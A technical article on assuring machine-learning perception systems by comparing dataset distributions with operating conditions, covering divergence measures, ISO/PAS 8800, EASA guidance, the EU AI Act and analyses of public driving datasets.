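# Comparing training data with operating conditions to assure machine perception

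## Classes, conditions and the two distributions to be compared

Machine perception turns sensor measurements, such as camera pixels or laser scanner (lidar) points, into a description of the surroundings, for example a pedestrian at the kerb, a truck ahead or a runway below. In most current systems, engineers collect images, have people mark the objects in them, and adjust the parameters of a neural network until its outputs agree with the marks, rather than writing rules by hand. The result is usually a detector, a network that draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class (the kind of object) and a confidence score. How the detector behaves on a wet road at midnight depends on the training images. If nearly all of them show dry roads at noon, nobody has specified or checked that behaviour.

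Before such a system goes into service, its makers need an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. One claim is that the training and test images resemble what the system will encounter in operation. To support it, engineers describe the dataset and the operating environment as distributions, which list how often each kind of object and each condition occurs, and measure how much the two distributions differ. Engineers can get the dataset's distribution by counting, but the operational one is harder to obtain because nobody has a full record of the conditions a system will encounter.

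### A test score belongs to a mix of conditions

An overall error rate is an average of the error rates in each condition, weighted by how many test examples come from that condition. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night. A test set with nine daytime pedestrians for every one at night gives a miss rate of 2.8%, while an even split gives 6% for the same detector.

A detector's accuracy can vary widely between conditions. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from the driving dataset BDD100K and tested them, without further training, on images of fog, rain, snow and night from another dataset, ACDC. They measured mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. Compared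 with clear days, the score fell by 50 to 63% at night, 19 to 35% in rain, 16 to 24% in snow and at most 3% in fog. The drop also varied by class. For YOLO11m, the detector with the best clear-day score, the score at night fell by 22% for cars, 35% for people, 78% for buses and 91% for trucks.

The night images contain only 22 trucks and 57 buses, yet these two classes make up half of the overall score. The study's design also does not justify attributing the whole drop to weather and light, as Mahin and colleagues do, because every clear image comes from one dataset and every adverse image from the other, with different cameras and streets. YOLO11m scored slightly higher in fog (0.688) than on clear days (0.682), which more likely reflects a difference between the datasets than any benefit of fog.

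Their summary figure, the Weather Robustness Index, also depends on a mix of conditions. It is the unweighted mean of the four adverse scores divided by the clear score, so fog counts as much as night. For YOLO11m, the index is 0.75. If 70% of adverse driving in a place happened at night, 20% in rain and 5% each in snow and fog (invented shares), weighting the scores by these shares would give 0.56.

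Conditions also occur together. In *Target-Oriented Single Domain Generalization* (2025), the detector Faster R-CNN, trained only on clear daytime images, scores 48.1 out of 100 on clear days, 34.4 on clear nights, 26.0 in rain at dusk and 12.4 in rain at night. A single score for "night" or "rain" would hide these differences. Newer methods score much higher, but even the best detector in *GIFT* (2026) reaches only 49.9 in rain at night, 16 points below its score for rain at dusk. These scores may not carry over to real rain, because the benchmark's makers generated the rainy images from dusk and night recordings, according to *Multi-Modal Guided Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2026). *RT-SDGOD* (2026) lists 26,158 images of clear nights and 2,494 of rainy nights in the same benchmark. That ratio depends on what the makers could collect and generate, so it does not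 measure how often it rains at night on any road.

### The design domain and the domain of use

The makers of an automated system state the conditions in which they designed it to work safely, such as road types, weather, light and speed. These conditions form its operational design domain (ODD). ASAM's *OpenODD*, a draft language for writing ODDs in machine-readable form, gives the example of a motorway system whose ODD might be four-lane divided roads in dry weather. The international standard for road vehicles, ISO 34503, sets requirements for a hierarchical taxonomy of operating conditions and for the format of an ODD (ISO, 2023). *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) lists the top level of the taxonomy as scenery elements, environmental conditions and dynamic elements.

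The same standard also defines the target operational domain (TOD). In the definition that BSI (2023), the British standards body, takes from ISO 34503, the TOD comprises the real-world conditions that an automated driving system may experience during its deployment. Some of these conditions may lie outside the ODD, such as rain for a shuttle designed for dry days but deployed in Bergen. The ODD may also include conditions that the system never meets, such as snow for a car driven only in Seville. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, treat the TOD as a superset of the ODD. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, read the standard as allowing the two domains to overlap partially or either one to be broader, which fits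 the Seville example better.

An ODD includes or excludes conditions such as rain at night, but it doesn't specify whether rain at night makes up 1% of the driving or 30%. Those frequencies have to come from the TOD. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore compare data only with the part of the TOD that lies inside the ODD, which makes sense if the vehicle reliably stops or hands over control when it leaves the ODD. In aviation, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes an ODD by its parameters, their admissible ranges and, where relevant, how often values occur over a period of time, so the ODD itself can include frequencies. Under either convention, engineers compare the dataset with a target distribution, which is the distribution estimated or assumed for operation.

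### Named attributes and raw sensor data

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two meanings of "the distribution of the data". The ODD distribution describes the world in categories that people chose, such as weather, road features and kinds of traffic participant. The sensor data distribution describes what reaches the network, such as pixels or lidar points with their labels, and it depends on both the state of the world and the sensor. Fitting a new camera changes the sensor data distribution without changing the ODD distribution, and an ageing lens has the same effect more slowly. Two datasets can therefore agree on every named attribute while their pixels differ systematically, for instance when a simulator produced one of them.

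Engineers cannot avoid this problem by comparing pixels alone. Nobody can specify how often each possible image should occur, and a test driver cannot work out from a difference in pixel statistics where to drive next. Cappi and colleagues, who work on a camera system that finds runways during landing, use an intermediate level by translating weather conditions into measurable image properties such as brightness and contrast. This translation needs its own justification, since an image may be dark because of dusk, cloud or a short exposure.

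A list of named attributes can leave out relevant properties that nobody thought to name. Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to determine all the relevant properties of the world. They give the example of the electric scooter, which is newer than many detection datasets. A detector would generally classify its rider as a pedestrian. Kaakai and colleagues use the word "novelty" for data that lie within an ODD as written but would fall outside it if it included one more parameter. A cloudburst is a novelty in this sense if the ODD specifies only whether it is raining.

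Each distribution also has a true version and a sampled version. The dataset is a finite sample, and so are the vehicle logs or weather records that engineers use to estimate the target distribution.

### From a list of conditions to a comparison

Engineers first choose the classes and the environmental attributes, which are named properties of the scene or surroundings such as rain, darkness or road width. ASAM concedes that no list of these attributes is exhaustive. An attribute is worth including if it plausibly changes how often the system errs or how much harm an error does.

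They then divide each attribute into bins, because rain rate, brightness and speed are continuous and must be grouped into values such as none, light and heavy before they can be counted. A cell is one combination of classes and attribute values, such as pedestrian, night and rain. The frequencies of all the cells make up the joint distribution. The frequencies of one attribute's values, regardless of the other attributes, make up its marginal distribution. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines the operational domain as the product of the value sets of all attributes, $D_1 \times D_2 \times \dots \times D_n$, so each added attribute multiplies the number of cells by its number of values. Five attributes with two values each give the 32 cells that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use in their example. Ten attributes with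 four values each would give 1,048,576 cells, which is more than the number of images in many datasets.

Standards mostly leave the bin boundaries to expert judgement. Coarser bins can make a dataset look closer to operating conditions, because merging two bins never raises the total variation distance, the simplest of the measures below, and may lower it.

Labels often carry less information than the names of the bins suggest. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of lidar detection, a recording from the nuScenes dataset counts as rainy if its text description contains the word "rain", and as a night recording if it contains "night". The rain label does not record intensity or distinguish falling rain from a wet road. Recordings in the clear group may show roads still wet from an earlier shower, and the rainy and clear groups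 also differ in place and traffic. Unlike the weather labels, the distance label depends on the detector, because it is based on where the detector places its box. A car that the detector misses therefore falls into no distance bin.

Once engineers have a labelled dataset, they need the target distribution, which they can estimate from traffic counts, weather archives or vehicle logs, or from expert judgement if these are unavailable. Some teams use a substitute. Cappi and colleagues, for example, assume that their test set represents the ODD faithfully and compare the training set with it. The two sets agree well on quantities such as the share of the image that a runway fills. But most of the images in both sets come from the same generator, and the comparison would not reveal a condition missing from both.

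After the comparison, engineers act on the gaps. They can collect or generate images for cells that have too few, give those cells more weight in training, explain why a gap does no harm, or narrow the ODD. The runway team restricted its ODD to clear daylight because its first image source, Google Earth Studio, offered neither bad weather nor realistic night scenes. It dropped the restriction after adding Microsoft Flight Simulator. Narrowing the ODD is a legitimate way to close a gap, provided that crews do switch the system off in rain.

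### Representativeness, completeness and balance

Three properties of a dataset appear throughout the literature, though authors define them differently. Representativeness is the degree to which the proportions in the dataset match the target distribution. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) applies this statistical definition to machine learning, so that key characteristics occur in a similar proportion in the sample and in the population. Completeness is the degree to which every required value or combination appears at least once. Balance is the degree to which each class or cell has enough examples, regardless of how often it occurs in operation.

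Definitions of representativeness, completeness and balance differ mostly in detail. Cappi and colleagues adopt a definition in which a representative dataset covers the full range of every parameter and matches each parameter's specified distribution, so representativeness already includes much of completeness. In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019), completeness concerns how samples are spread across the input domain and its subspaces with respect to the intended use, while balance concerns the features within the dataset. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) builds on similar terms. It gives an example of a completeness requirement in which data for a vehicle should cover all times of day, sunlight, cloud, rural roads lit by headlights and streets lit by lamps. Its example of poor balance is a model for predicting acute kidney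 failure that was trained on data from patients who were 93.6% male.

Each property can hold while another fails. Suppose 58% of driving in a place happens on clear days, 12% on rainy days, 22% on clear nights and 8% on rainy nights. A dataset of 1,000 images in exactly these proportions is representative and complete, but it has only 80 images of rainy nights. If one image in twenty shows a pedestrian, a model has four examples from which to learn what a pedestrian looks like on a rainy night. A dataset with 250 images in each cell is complete and balanced by condition, but far from representative. A third dataset might contain equal numbers of cars, trucks and pedestrians, all photographed at noon, which makes it balanced by class but leaves it with no night images. A dataset can also omit a cell that accounts for one drive in a thousand and still match the target distribution almost perfectly.

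Which property to prefer depends on what the data are for. A representative test set gives a direct estimate of the average error in operation. For training, engineers often deliberately depart from the operating proportions. Abrecht and colleagues point out that rare events with severe outcomes can affect safety as much as frequent ones, and describe oversampling as a way to create an exposure adjusted for severity. A poor match between training data and operation can therefore be a defect or a design decision, and the distance between the distributions can't be used to tell which.

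### Three measures of difference and a worked example

Let $p_k$ be the share of cell $k$ in operation and $q_k$ its share in the dataset. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$D_{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

The total variation distance between the two distributions runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no cell in common. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of cells. It is also the fraction of the dataset one would have to replace for a perfect match.

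The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from operation to data is

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The measure is expressed in nats when natural logarithms are used. It is zero for identical distributions and has no upper limit. It is asymmetric, so exchanging $p$ and $q$ changes the result. It grows sharply where the probability is substantial in operation but almost zero in the data.

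The chi-squared statistic compares counts. If the dataset has $n$ images, of which $O_k$ fall in cell $k$, and operation would lead one to expect $E_k = n p_k$, then

$$\chi^2 = \sum_k \frac{(O_k - E_k)^2}{E_k} = n\sum_k \frac{(q_k - p_k)^2}{p_k}$$

A large value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a deviation in a random sample from the target distribution.

The driving conditions from the last example now serve as the target for two datasets.

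| Cell | Operation | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, clear | 58% | 78% | 50% |
| Day, rain | 12% | 10% | 20% |
| Night, clear | 22% | 11% | 30% |
| Night, rain | 8% | 1% | 0% |

In dataset A, as in many real collections, clear days dominate. Its shares differ from those in operation by 0.20, 0.02, 0.11 and 0.07, which add up to 0.40, so the total variation distance is 0.20. Half of this comes from the surplus of clear days, the least worrying difference. The KL divergence from operation to data is about 0.17 nats, the sum of −0.172 for clear days, 0.022 for rainy days, 0.152 for clear nights and 0.166 for rainy nights. The first three terms nearly cancel, so the total is almost equal to the term for rainy nights, whose share in the dataset is an eighth of their share in operation. The divergence from data to operation is only 0.12 nats, so a KL figure is of little use without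 the order of its arguments.

If dataset A had 100 images, its chi-squared statistic would be 18.9. The usual 5% threshold for four cells is 7.8, so chance is a poor explanation for the mismatch. But for a given mismatch, the statistic grows in proportion to the number of images. A dataset of 100,000 images might match operation except for having one percentage point too many clear days and one too few clear nights. Its total variation distance would be 0.01, but its chi-squared statistic would be 63. On a large dataset, the test will reject nearly any match, even if the difference is harmless. The test also assumes that images are drawn independently, but driving datasets often consist of video in which successive frames are nearly identical.

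Dataset B has a different problem: it contains no images of rain at night. Its proportions otherwise match those in operation, where 70% of driving happens by day and 30% at night, 80% in clear weather and 20% in rain. Checking one attribute at a time, in line with the parameter-by-parameter definition of representativeness, would therefore miss the gap. These two marginal distributions are compatible with any share of rainy nights from 0 to 20%. If rain and darkness were independent, the share would be 6%, the product of 30% and 20%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues warn against relying on such products because conditions are correlated. For example, there is less traffic at night, and fog occurs in certain regions and seasons.

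On the joint distribution, the measures differ on how well dataset B matches operation. Each cell is off by 0.08, so the total variation distance is 0.16, which makes dataset B look better than dataset A, at 0.20. The KL divergence from operation to data is infinite because the formula divides 0.08 by zero. Analysts often avoid the infinity by adding a small number to every cell, but the result then depends on that number. For a dataset of 1,000 images, adding one image to each cell gives 0.31 nats, and adding a hundredth of an image gives 0.68. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use alongside total variation, stays finite because it compares each distribution with the average of the two. It is 0.033 nats for dataset A and 0.037 for dataset B, out of a maximum of 0.69, so it hardly distinguishes a sparse cell from an empty one. Listing the empty cells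 next to whichever distance the engineers report would show at once that rainy nights are missing.

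## What ISO/PAS 8800, EASA and the EU AI Act ask of the data

The distances in the worked example do not show how closely a dataset must match the target distribution before a system goes into service. Developers in Europe can consult three texts on this question. ISO/PAS 8800:2024 is a specification for the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued guidance for companies seeking approval for machine learning in aviation. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is binding law, but it applies to cars, aircraft and trains only indirectly. All three call for representative data. Neither the Act nor EASA's data objectives set a maximum distance or a minimum number of examples per cell, and under ISO/PAS 8800 developers derive such figures themselves.

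### ISO/PAS 8800: from safety requirements to dataset requirements

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a guide to ISO/PAS 8800 by engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, lists the specification's nine dataset properties: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. It explains completeness and independence in particular. Completeness here covers safety-critical scenarios, plausible disturbances of the data and fully populated metadata, as well as the presence of every required combination. Independence means that no information leaks between the training and test sets. Leaks occur when consecutive frames of one video end up in both sets, or when both sets come from the same streets in the same weather.

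Developers derive data requirements from the system's intended function, safety requirements and ODD, mapping each to something the dataset must contain. They then search for omissions with established safety analysis methods. In a hazard and operability study, for example, analysts apply guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the planned data, and applying "no" to pedestrians at night exposes a missing condition. In a fault tree analysis, they work backwards from a hazard to its possible causes, such as too few examples of pedestrians. Developers add a dataset requirement for each omission and repeat the analysis when they design and build the dataset. In AMLAS, developers similarly derive data requirements from safety requirements.

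ISO/PAS 8800 also separates verification, which confirms that the dataset meets its requirements, from validation, which confirms that it suits the intended use. Dataset B in the worked example has no rainy nights, yet it would pass verification against a requirement for 30% night and 20% rain. Only validation could show that the requirement was inadequate.

Abbaspour and colleagues illustrate the process with their own requirements. One sets a minimum of 2,200 frames for the real-world test set, another sets a minimum of 10,000 fully annotated images for training and validation, and a third caps the occlusion of annotated pedestrians at 70%. None of them addresses how much of the data should come from each condition, so 10,000 images taken at noon would satisfy the second. The third excludes people who are mostly hidden, such as someone stepping out between parked cars, although vehicles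 will encounter them. Reviewers are supposed to make sure that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the ODD, but the example includes no calculation.

Such a calculation could start from a safety requirement. Suppose a detector may miss at most 1% of pedestrians on rainy nights, and the developer wants 95% confidence that it meets this limit. Even if the detector misses nobody in the test, the developer needs 299 independent examples of pedestrians on rainy nights, because $0.99^{299}$ is just below 0.05. In the worked example, 8% of driving happens on rainy nights, so 176 of the 2,200 frames would show those conditions. If one frame in twenty shows a pedestrian, only about nine of the 176 would count. A test set in operating proportions would need about 75,000 frames to include enough examples. Alternatively, the developer could collect rainy-night frames separately and report their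 miss rate on its own.

### EASA's objectives for aviation

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (concept paper, Issue 02, March 2024) covers data in more detail than the other texts. Level 1 covers systems that assist people, and Level 2 covers systems that work in a team with them. The paper sets numbered objectives for the applicant, the company seeking approval. Most objectives come with "anticipated means of compliance", which are methods EASA expects to accept. EASA does not regard the paper as definitive guidance.

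Under objective DA-03, the applicant defines the parameters of the ODD. EASA uses "ODD" only for the machine-learning part of a system and calls the conditions for the whole system its operational domain. The ODD may be narrower than the operational domain, for instance in the weather it allows, or in exceptional cases wider for some parameters. The ODD can include properties of the sensor image such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The permitted range of one parameter may depend on the value of another, and experts review both the ranges and these dependencies.

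Under Objective DA-04, the applicant then writes down requirements for the data, including their origin, accuracy, completeness and representativeness, and the independence of the training, validation and test sets. The means of compliance call for these requirements for each type of data that represents an operating parameter. An applicant could read this as permission to check one parameter at a time, although EASA recognises in its description of the ODD that parameters depend on one another.

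The applicant verifies the data under objective DM-07. To assess completeness, EASA suggests dividing the input space into hypercubes, the many-dimensional equivalent of the cells in a table, and counting the data points in each. The applicant chooses how finely to divide each parameter. EASA concedes that reliable information about how often phenomena occur in the ODD is hard to get and that most assessments need extensive expert judgement.

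For representativeness, the anticipated means DM-07-2 describe data sampled "uniformly (according to the right distribution)" and independently from the input space. This could mean equal numbers from each condition or the proportions met in operation. In the worked example, a dataset with equal numbers of images in all four cells would be at a total variation distance of 0.33 from the operating mix, farther than either of the flawed datasets. The words in brackets suggest that EASA means the operating proportions. But one of its suggested completeness checks favours balance, because it projects the data onto a two- or three-dimensional plot that the points should fill evenly.

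EASA lists standard goodness-of-fit tests, including the chi-squared test, for simple parameters such as altitude, time of day or image brightness. It warns that these tests may be too shallow for images, since nobody can codify every possible background. One alternative is a discriminator, a function that takes a dataset and returns the probability that it comes from the intended distribution. The applicant decides how high that probability should be for data that do come from the distribution and how low for data that do not. EASA also advises applicants to set the requirements for choosing and checking a method before they use it, so that they do not pick whichever method favours their data.

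Two later objectives also concern coverage. Under DM-08, the applicant confirms that the test set covers the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", and reassesses the ODD itself. The means for LM-16 include evaluating the trained model's performance across all pairs of ODD parameters. If the applicant checks every pair of values, this evaluation would expose the missing rainy nights in dataset B. However, it tests only completeness, because a pair counts as covered whether it makes up 1% or 30% of the test set.

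EASA also says the test set should ideally consist of real data, supplemented with synthetic data where appropriate. The runway dataset of Cappi and colleagues falls short of this because most of its test images come from a generator. EASA's list of errors to look for includes reliance on a single source and differences between the cameras used in development and in operation.

### Why EASA needs representative data for its performance guarantees

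EASA treats completeness and representativeness as prerequisites for objective LM-04, which calls for a quantified limit on how much worse a model may perform in operation than in development. One such limit, from statistical learning theory, is

$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $G$ is the gap between the error on the training data and the expected error in operation, $N$ is the number of training examples, $d$ measures the complexity of the family of models, and $\delta$ is the probability that the limit fails. With a million examples, a complexity of 10,000 and $\delta$ at 5%, the gap could be as large as 23 percentage points. This would be useless for a detector that must miss no more than 2% of pedestrians. EASA acknowledges that for large neural networks these limits are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of data.

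A separate test set gives a tighter limit that does not depend on the model's complexity. With 10,000 independent test images, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, puts the measured error rate within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate with 95% confidence. But both limits assume that the examples come from the same distribution as the inputs in operation. If the test set has too few rainy nights, the 1.4-point margin applies to a different mix of conditions from the one the system will meet. Adding images in the same proportions narrows the margin but does not correct the mismatch.

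### What the MLEAP project found

EASA expected further methods from MLEAP, a two-year research project by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis. Its final report, the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), divides the assessment of completeness and representativeness into more than fifteen factors, which concern the design of the ODD, the development process and other aspects of data quality. The researchers drew on more than 80 references and tested the methods they considered applicable, first on small datasets, then on larger ones they knew well, and finally on three aviation cases: transcribing air traffic control speech, detecting damage on aircraft, and ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones.

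The methods gave usable results for tables and images but unhelpful ones for speech. Most were designed for other purposes and did not measure completeness or representativeness directly. None could isolate the influence of even a few of the factors. The consortium says the information from all of them is "fuzzy" and needs rigorous expert analysis, but it considers the methods useful for structuring an assessment. A score from one of these methods is therefore not enough for an applicant to show that the data are representative.

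In the MLEAP Consortium's general approach, engineers use the ODD to specify which data to collect, then use the trained model's behaviour to identify changes the dataset needs. The second step can reveal an attribute that nobody thought to list, for instance when a detector fails repeatedly on wet roads after the rain has stopped. However, once engineers have adjusted the data in response to test results, the test set may no longer be independent, and EASA warns that they may need a new one.

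### Article 10 of the AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) applies to high-risk AI systems trained on data. Training, validation and test sets must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. They must have "appropriate statistical properties", including, where applicable, for the people on whom the system is to be used. To the extent that the purpose requires, they must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of the intended use. For example, images from Seville would probably not be enough for a shuttle in Bergen. Developers must identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

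The Act sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently" or "appropriate". It also allows a combination of datasets to meet these criteria where a single one does not, so a team could combine a training set of mostly clear days with another of mostly rainy nights. EASA is stricter, asking applicants to attend to the completeness and representativeness of each of the three sets. This matters most for the test set, because extra rainy nights in the training data do not correct an error rate measured on clear days.

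Article 10 does not apply directly to most vehicles, because they fall under the laws listed in Annex I, Section B. Under Article 2(2), as adopted in 2024, only a few other provisions of the Act apply to high-risk systems in products covered by those laws. Some of these provisions amend the laws themselves.

| Sector | Law in Annex I, Section B | Amended by |
|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | Regulations (EU) 2018/858 and 2019/2144 | Articles 107 and 109 |
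| Aircraft | Regulation (EU) 2018/1139 | Article 108 |
| Trains | Directive (EU) 2016/797 | Article 106 |

Under these amendments, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 10, into account when it adopts further rules on AI safety components in the sector. A car maker will therefore have to show that its pedestrian data are representative only if the vehicle rules come to require it. The aviation entry in Section B names unmanned aircraft, but Article 108 also covers the Commission's rules on airworthiness and air traffic management.

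A camera system that serves as a safety component in managing traffic at a road junction falls under Annex III of the Act, so Article 10 will apply to it directly once the obligations for such systems take effect. The detector in a car waiting at the same junction, however, remains subject to the vehicle rules.

### The rules in late 2026

Aviation is furthest along in turning these demands into rules of its own. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the rulemaking task on Issue 02 of the concept paper and give the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems as the reason for it. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to EASA's (2026) paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning in Level 1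 and 2 systems (Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*).

Public comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to individual domains of aviation. Numerical limits would fit naturally there, since a data gap that is acceptable for a runway detector may be unacceptable for collision avoidance.

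In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present. A gap in the data matters more when no pilot is there to notice an obstacle the system has missed.

ISO/PAS 8800, which covers road vehicles, is a publicly available specification, which ISO issues ahead of a full standard. Its initial life is at most three years, so ISO has until the end of 2027 to extend, convert or withdraw it. Working groups of the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations developed an assessment method for automated driving systems as groundwork for a UN regulation. The method combines audits of the manufacturer with simulation, track tests, road tests and monitoring in service to examine the manufacturer's processes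 and how the vehicle behaves. A comparison of training data with operating conditions can support the manufacturer's case, but the method does not depend on figures such as the share of rainy nights in a dataset.

### Limits and bins that developers set themselves

Developers who follow these texts still have to choose the bins, the minimum number of examples in each, and the largest acceptable distance or the significance level of a test. The figures of 25, 50, 75 and 100% in the concept paper are part of a visual tool that shows how much of a dataset falls under a given pattern, not thresholds for passing. EASA also mentions completeness constraints that an algorithm could check, but says somebody would have to define them beforehand.

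An earlier proposal, the *Dataset Definition Standard* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2021), recommends how to collect and annotate data and divide them into training, validation and test sets. It describes itself as a work in progress because good practice was still changing.

Leaving out a universal limit on distance makes sense because the same distance can be harmless for one detector and dangerous for another. The detector discussed earlier misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night. If weather makes no difference to it and pedestrians are equally common in all conditions, it misses 4.4% overall in the driving mix of the worked example. A test on dataset B, at a total variation distance of 0.16, also gives 4.4%, since the dataset has the right share of night images. If the detector instead misses 40% on rainy nights, its miss rate in operation rises to 6.8%, but dataset B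 still gives 4.4%. A limit of 0.18 would accept the dataset in both cases.

Developers who set their own limits can also choose ones that suit the data they already have. EASA's advice to set requirements for a method before using it offers some protection. It makes sense to apply the same advice to the bins, because an applicant who chose the bins after seeing dataset B could merge rain with clear weather, keep only day and night, and report a distance of zero.

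## Public driving datasets checked against two uses: adaptive cruise control and city trucks

Developers without their own recordings often start from public driving datasets, which research groups and companies collected for general purposes. Two studies each derived requirements from a particular use and checked existing datasets against them. *Domain-centric ADAS datasets* (Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz, 2023) covers adaptive cruise control, which holds a car's speed and keeps a safe distance from whatever is ahead. *Towards Safer Cities* (Kroth, Martinez and Peters, 2026) covers trucks in the streets of Darmstadt.

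### How far ahead cruise control has to detect an obstacle

A car travelling at speed $v$ and braking at a constant rate $a$ stops after $v/a$ seconds. In that time it covers the distance

$$s = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Diviš and colleagues take the speeds from German traffic rules and set the deceleration at 7 m/s², the cautious end of the 7 to 10 m/s² range they give for dry roads.

| Road | Speed | Time to stop | Distance |
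|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 130 km/h | 5.14 s | 92.58 m |
| Country road | 100 km/h | 4.00 s | 55.11 m |
| City | 50 km/h | 2.00 s | 14 m |

A dataset for cruise control on motorways should therefore contain labelled objects more than about 93 m away.

Several of the assumptions make this distance too short. On German motorways 130 km/h is only a recommended speed, and a car doing 180 km/h would need 179 m. The calculation also omits reaction time, and a one-second delay adds 36 m at 130 km/h. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s² (an assumed value), the distance grows to 162 m. Assuming a stationary obstacle, however, makes the distance too long for a car approaching moving traffic. Behind a truck at 80 km/h, the German limit for heavy vehicles, the car has to slow by only 50 km/h and gains about 14 m on the truck while braking.

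The 93 m figure is therefore not a safety limit in itself. It is useful because anyone who disagrees with the deceleration or reaction time can change that value and calculate a new requirement.

### Objects beyond the braking distance

Diviš and colleagues examined six datasets that combine camera images with lidar and three-dimensional boxes, so that every labelled object has a known distance. They used only the front cameras, because cruise control depends on what is ahead of the vehicle. They excluded BDD100K, the source of the clear-weather images in Mahin and colleagues' experiment, because it has no lidar data.

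| Dataset | Pedestrians beyond 92.58 m | Vehicles beyond 92.58 m | Suspect boxes | Nearly static images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONCE | 0 | 0 | 212 | 358 |
| nuScenes | 6 | 2,464 | 4,742 | 786 |
| A2D2 | 0 | 4 | 563 | 157 |
| Lyft Level 5 | 55 | 1,574 | 146 | 59 |
| Waymo Open | 0 | 0 | 6,935 | 895 |
| KITTI | 0 | 0 | 288 | 77 |

Three of the six datasets have no labelled pedestrian or vehicle at motorway braking distance. This is weak evidence that the roads were empty at that distance. Waymo's lidar data stop at 75 m, so no box could lie at 93 m. Diviš and colleagues also blame low camera resolution, labelling rules that skip objects below a certain size in pixels, and the conditions during recording. Distant cars may well be visible in the images but unlabelled, and standard training then treats them as background. A detector can therefore learn to ignore objects it should brake for,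 and more recordings under the same labelling rule would not help.

The study's plot of distances includes 2,686 pedestrians from nuScenes, which looks too low. In *nuScenes*, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) report an average of seven pedestrians at each of 40,000 annotated moments, or about 280,000 boxes. The front camera covers roughly a fifth of the surroundings, so the plot should include tens of thousands. The dataset has separate classes for adults, children, construction workers and police officers, and an error in merging them could explain the difference.

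Diviš and colleagues conclude that none of the six datasets they examined has enough information for safe automated driving on motorways. Some newer datasets include labelled objects much farther away. In *MAN TruckScenes*, Fent, Kuttenreich and colleagues (2024) compare the distance within which 99.9% of a dataset's boxes lie. It is 80 m for Waymo, 91 m for KITTI and 141 m for nuScenes, compared with 214 m for Argoverse 2 and 226 m for their own TruckScenes, which they recorded with a truck in Germany. Half of the boxes in TruckScenes are more than 75 m away, compared with less than 1% in nuScenes and Waymo.

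### Why an even spread of sizes and distances is a poor target

Most labelled objects are close. Cars in A2D2, for example, are 18.76 m away on average. Even so, most bounding boxes are small. The highest mean box size for people is 9.1% of the image, in KITTI.

Diviš and colleagues say that training and validation data should be spread evenly over sizes and distances. They measure the departure from an even spread with the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another, based on how much probability has to move and how far. Unlike total variation, it is smaller when a surplus at 20 m is offset by a shortage at 30 m than by one at 100 m. For distances to vehicles, the values range from 0.50 (Lyft) to 0.81 (A2D2), and for distances to pedestrians, from 0.60 (Lyft) to 0.89 (KITTI). For the image sizes of small vehicles, the values for all six datasets are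 between 0.96 and 0.99.

An even spread is a form of balance that a dataset matching real traffic would not have. An even spread of distances also conflicts with an even spread of box sizes, because the area of an object in the image falls with the square of its distance. A car that fills the image at 3 m fills about 6% of it at 12 m. If cars were spread evenly between 3 and 120 m, 92% of them would fill less than that 6%. The scores for box size therefore mostly reflect geometry. For cruise control, a more useful target would be a minimum number of examples in each distance band, with the braking distances as boundaries.

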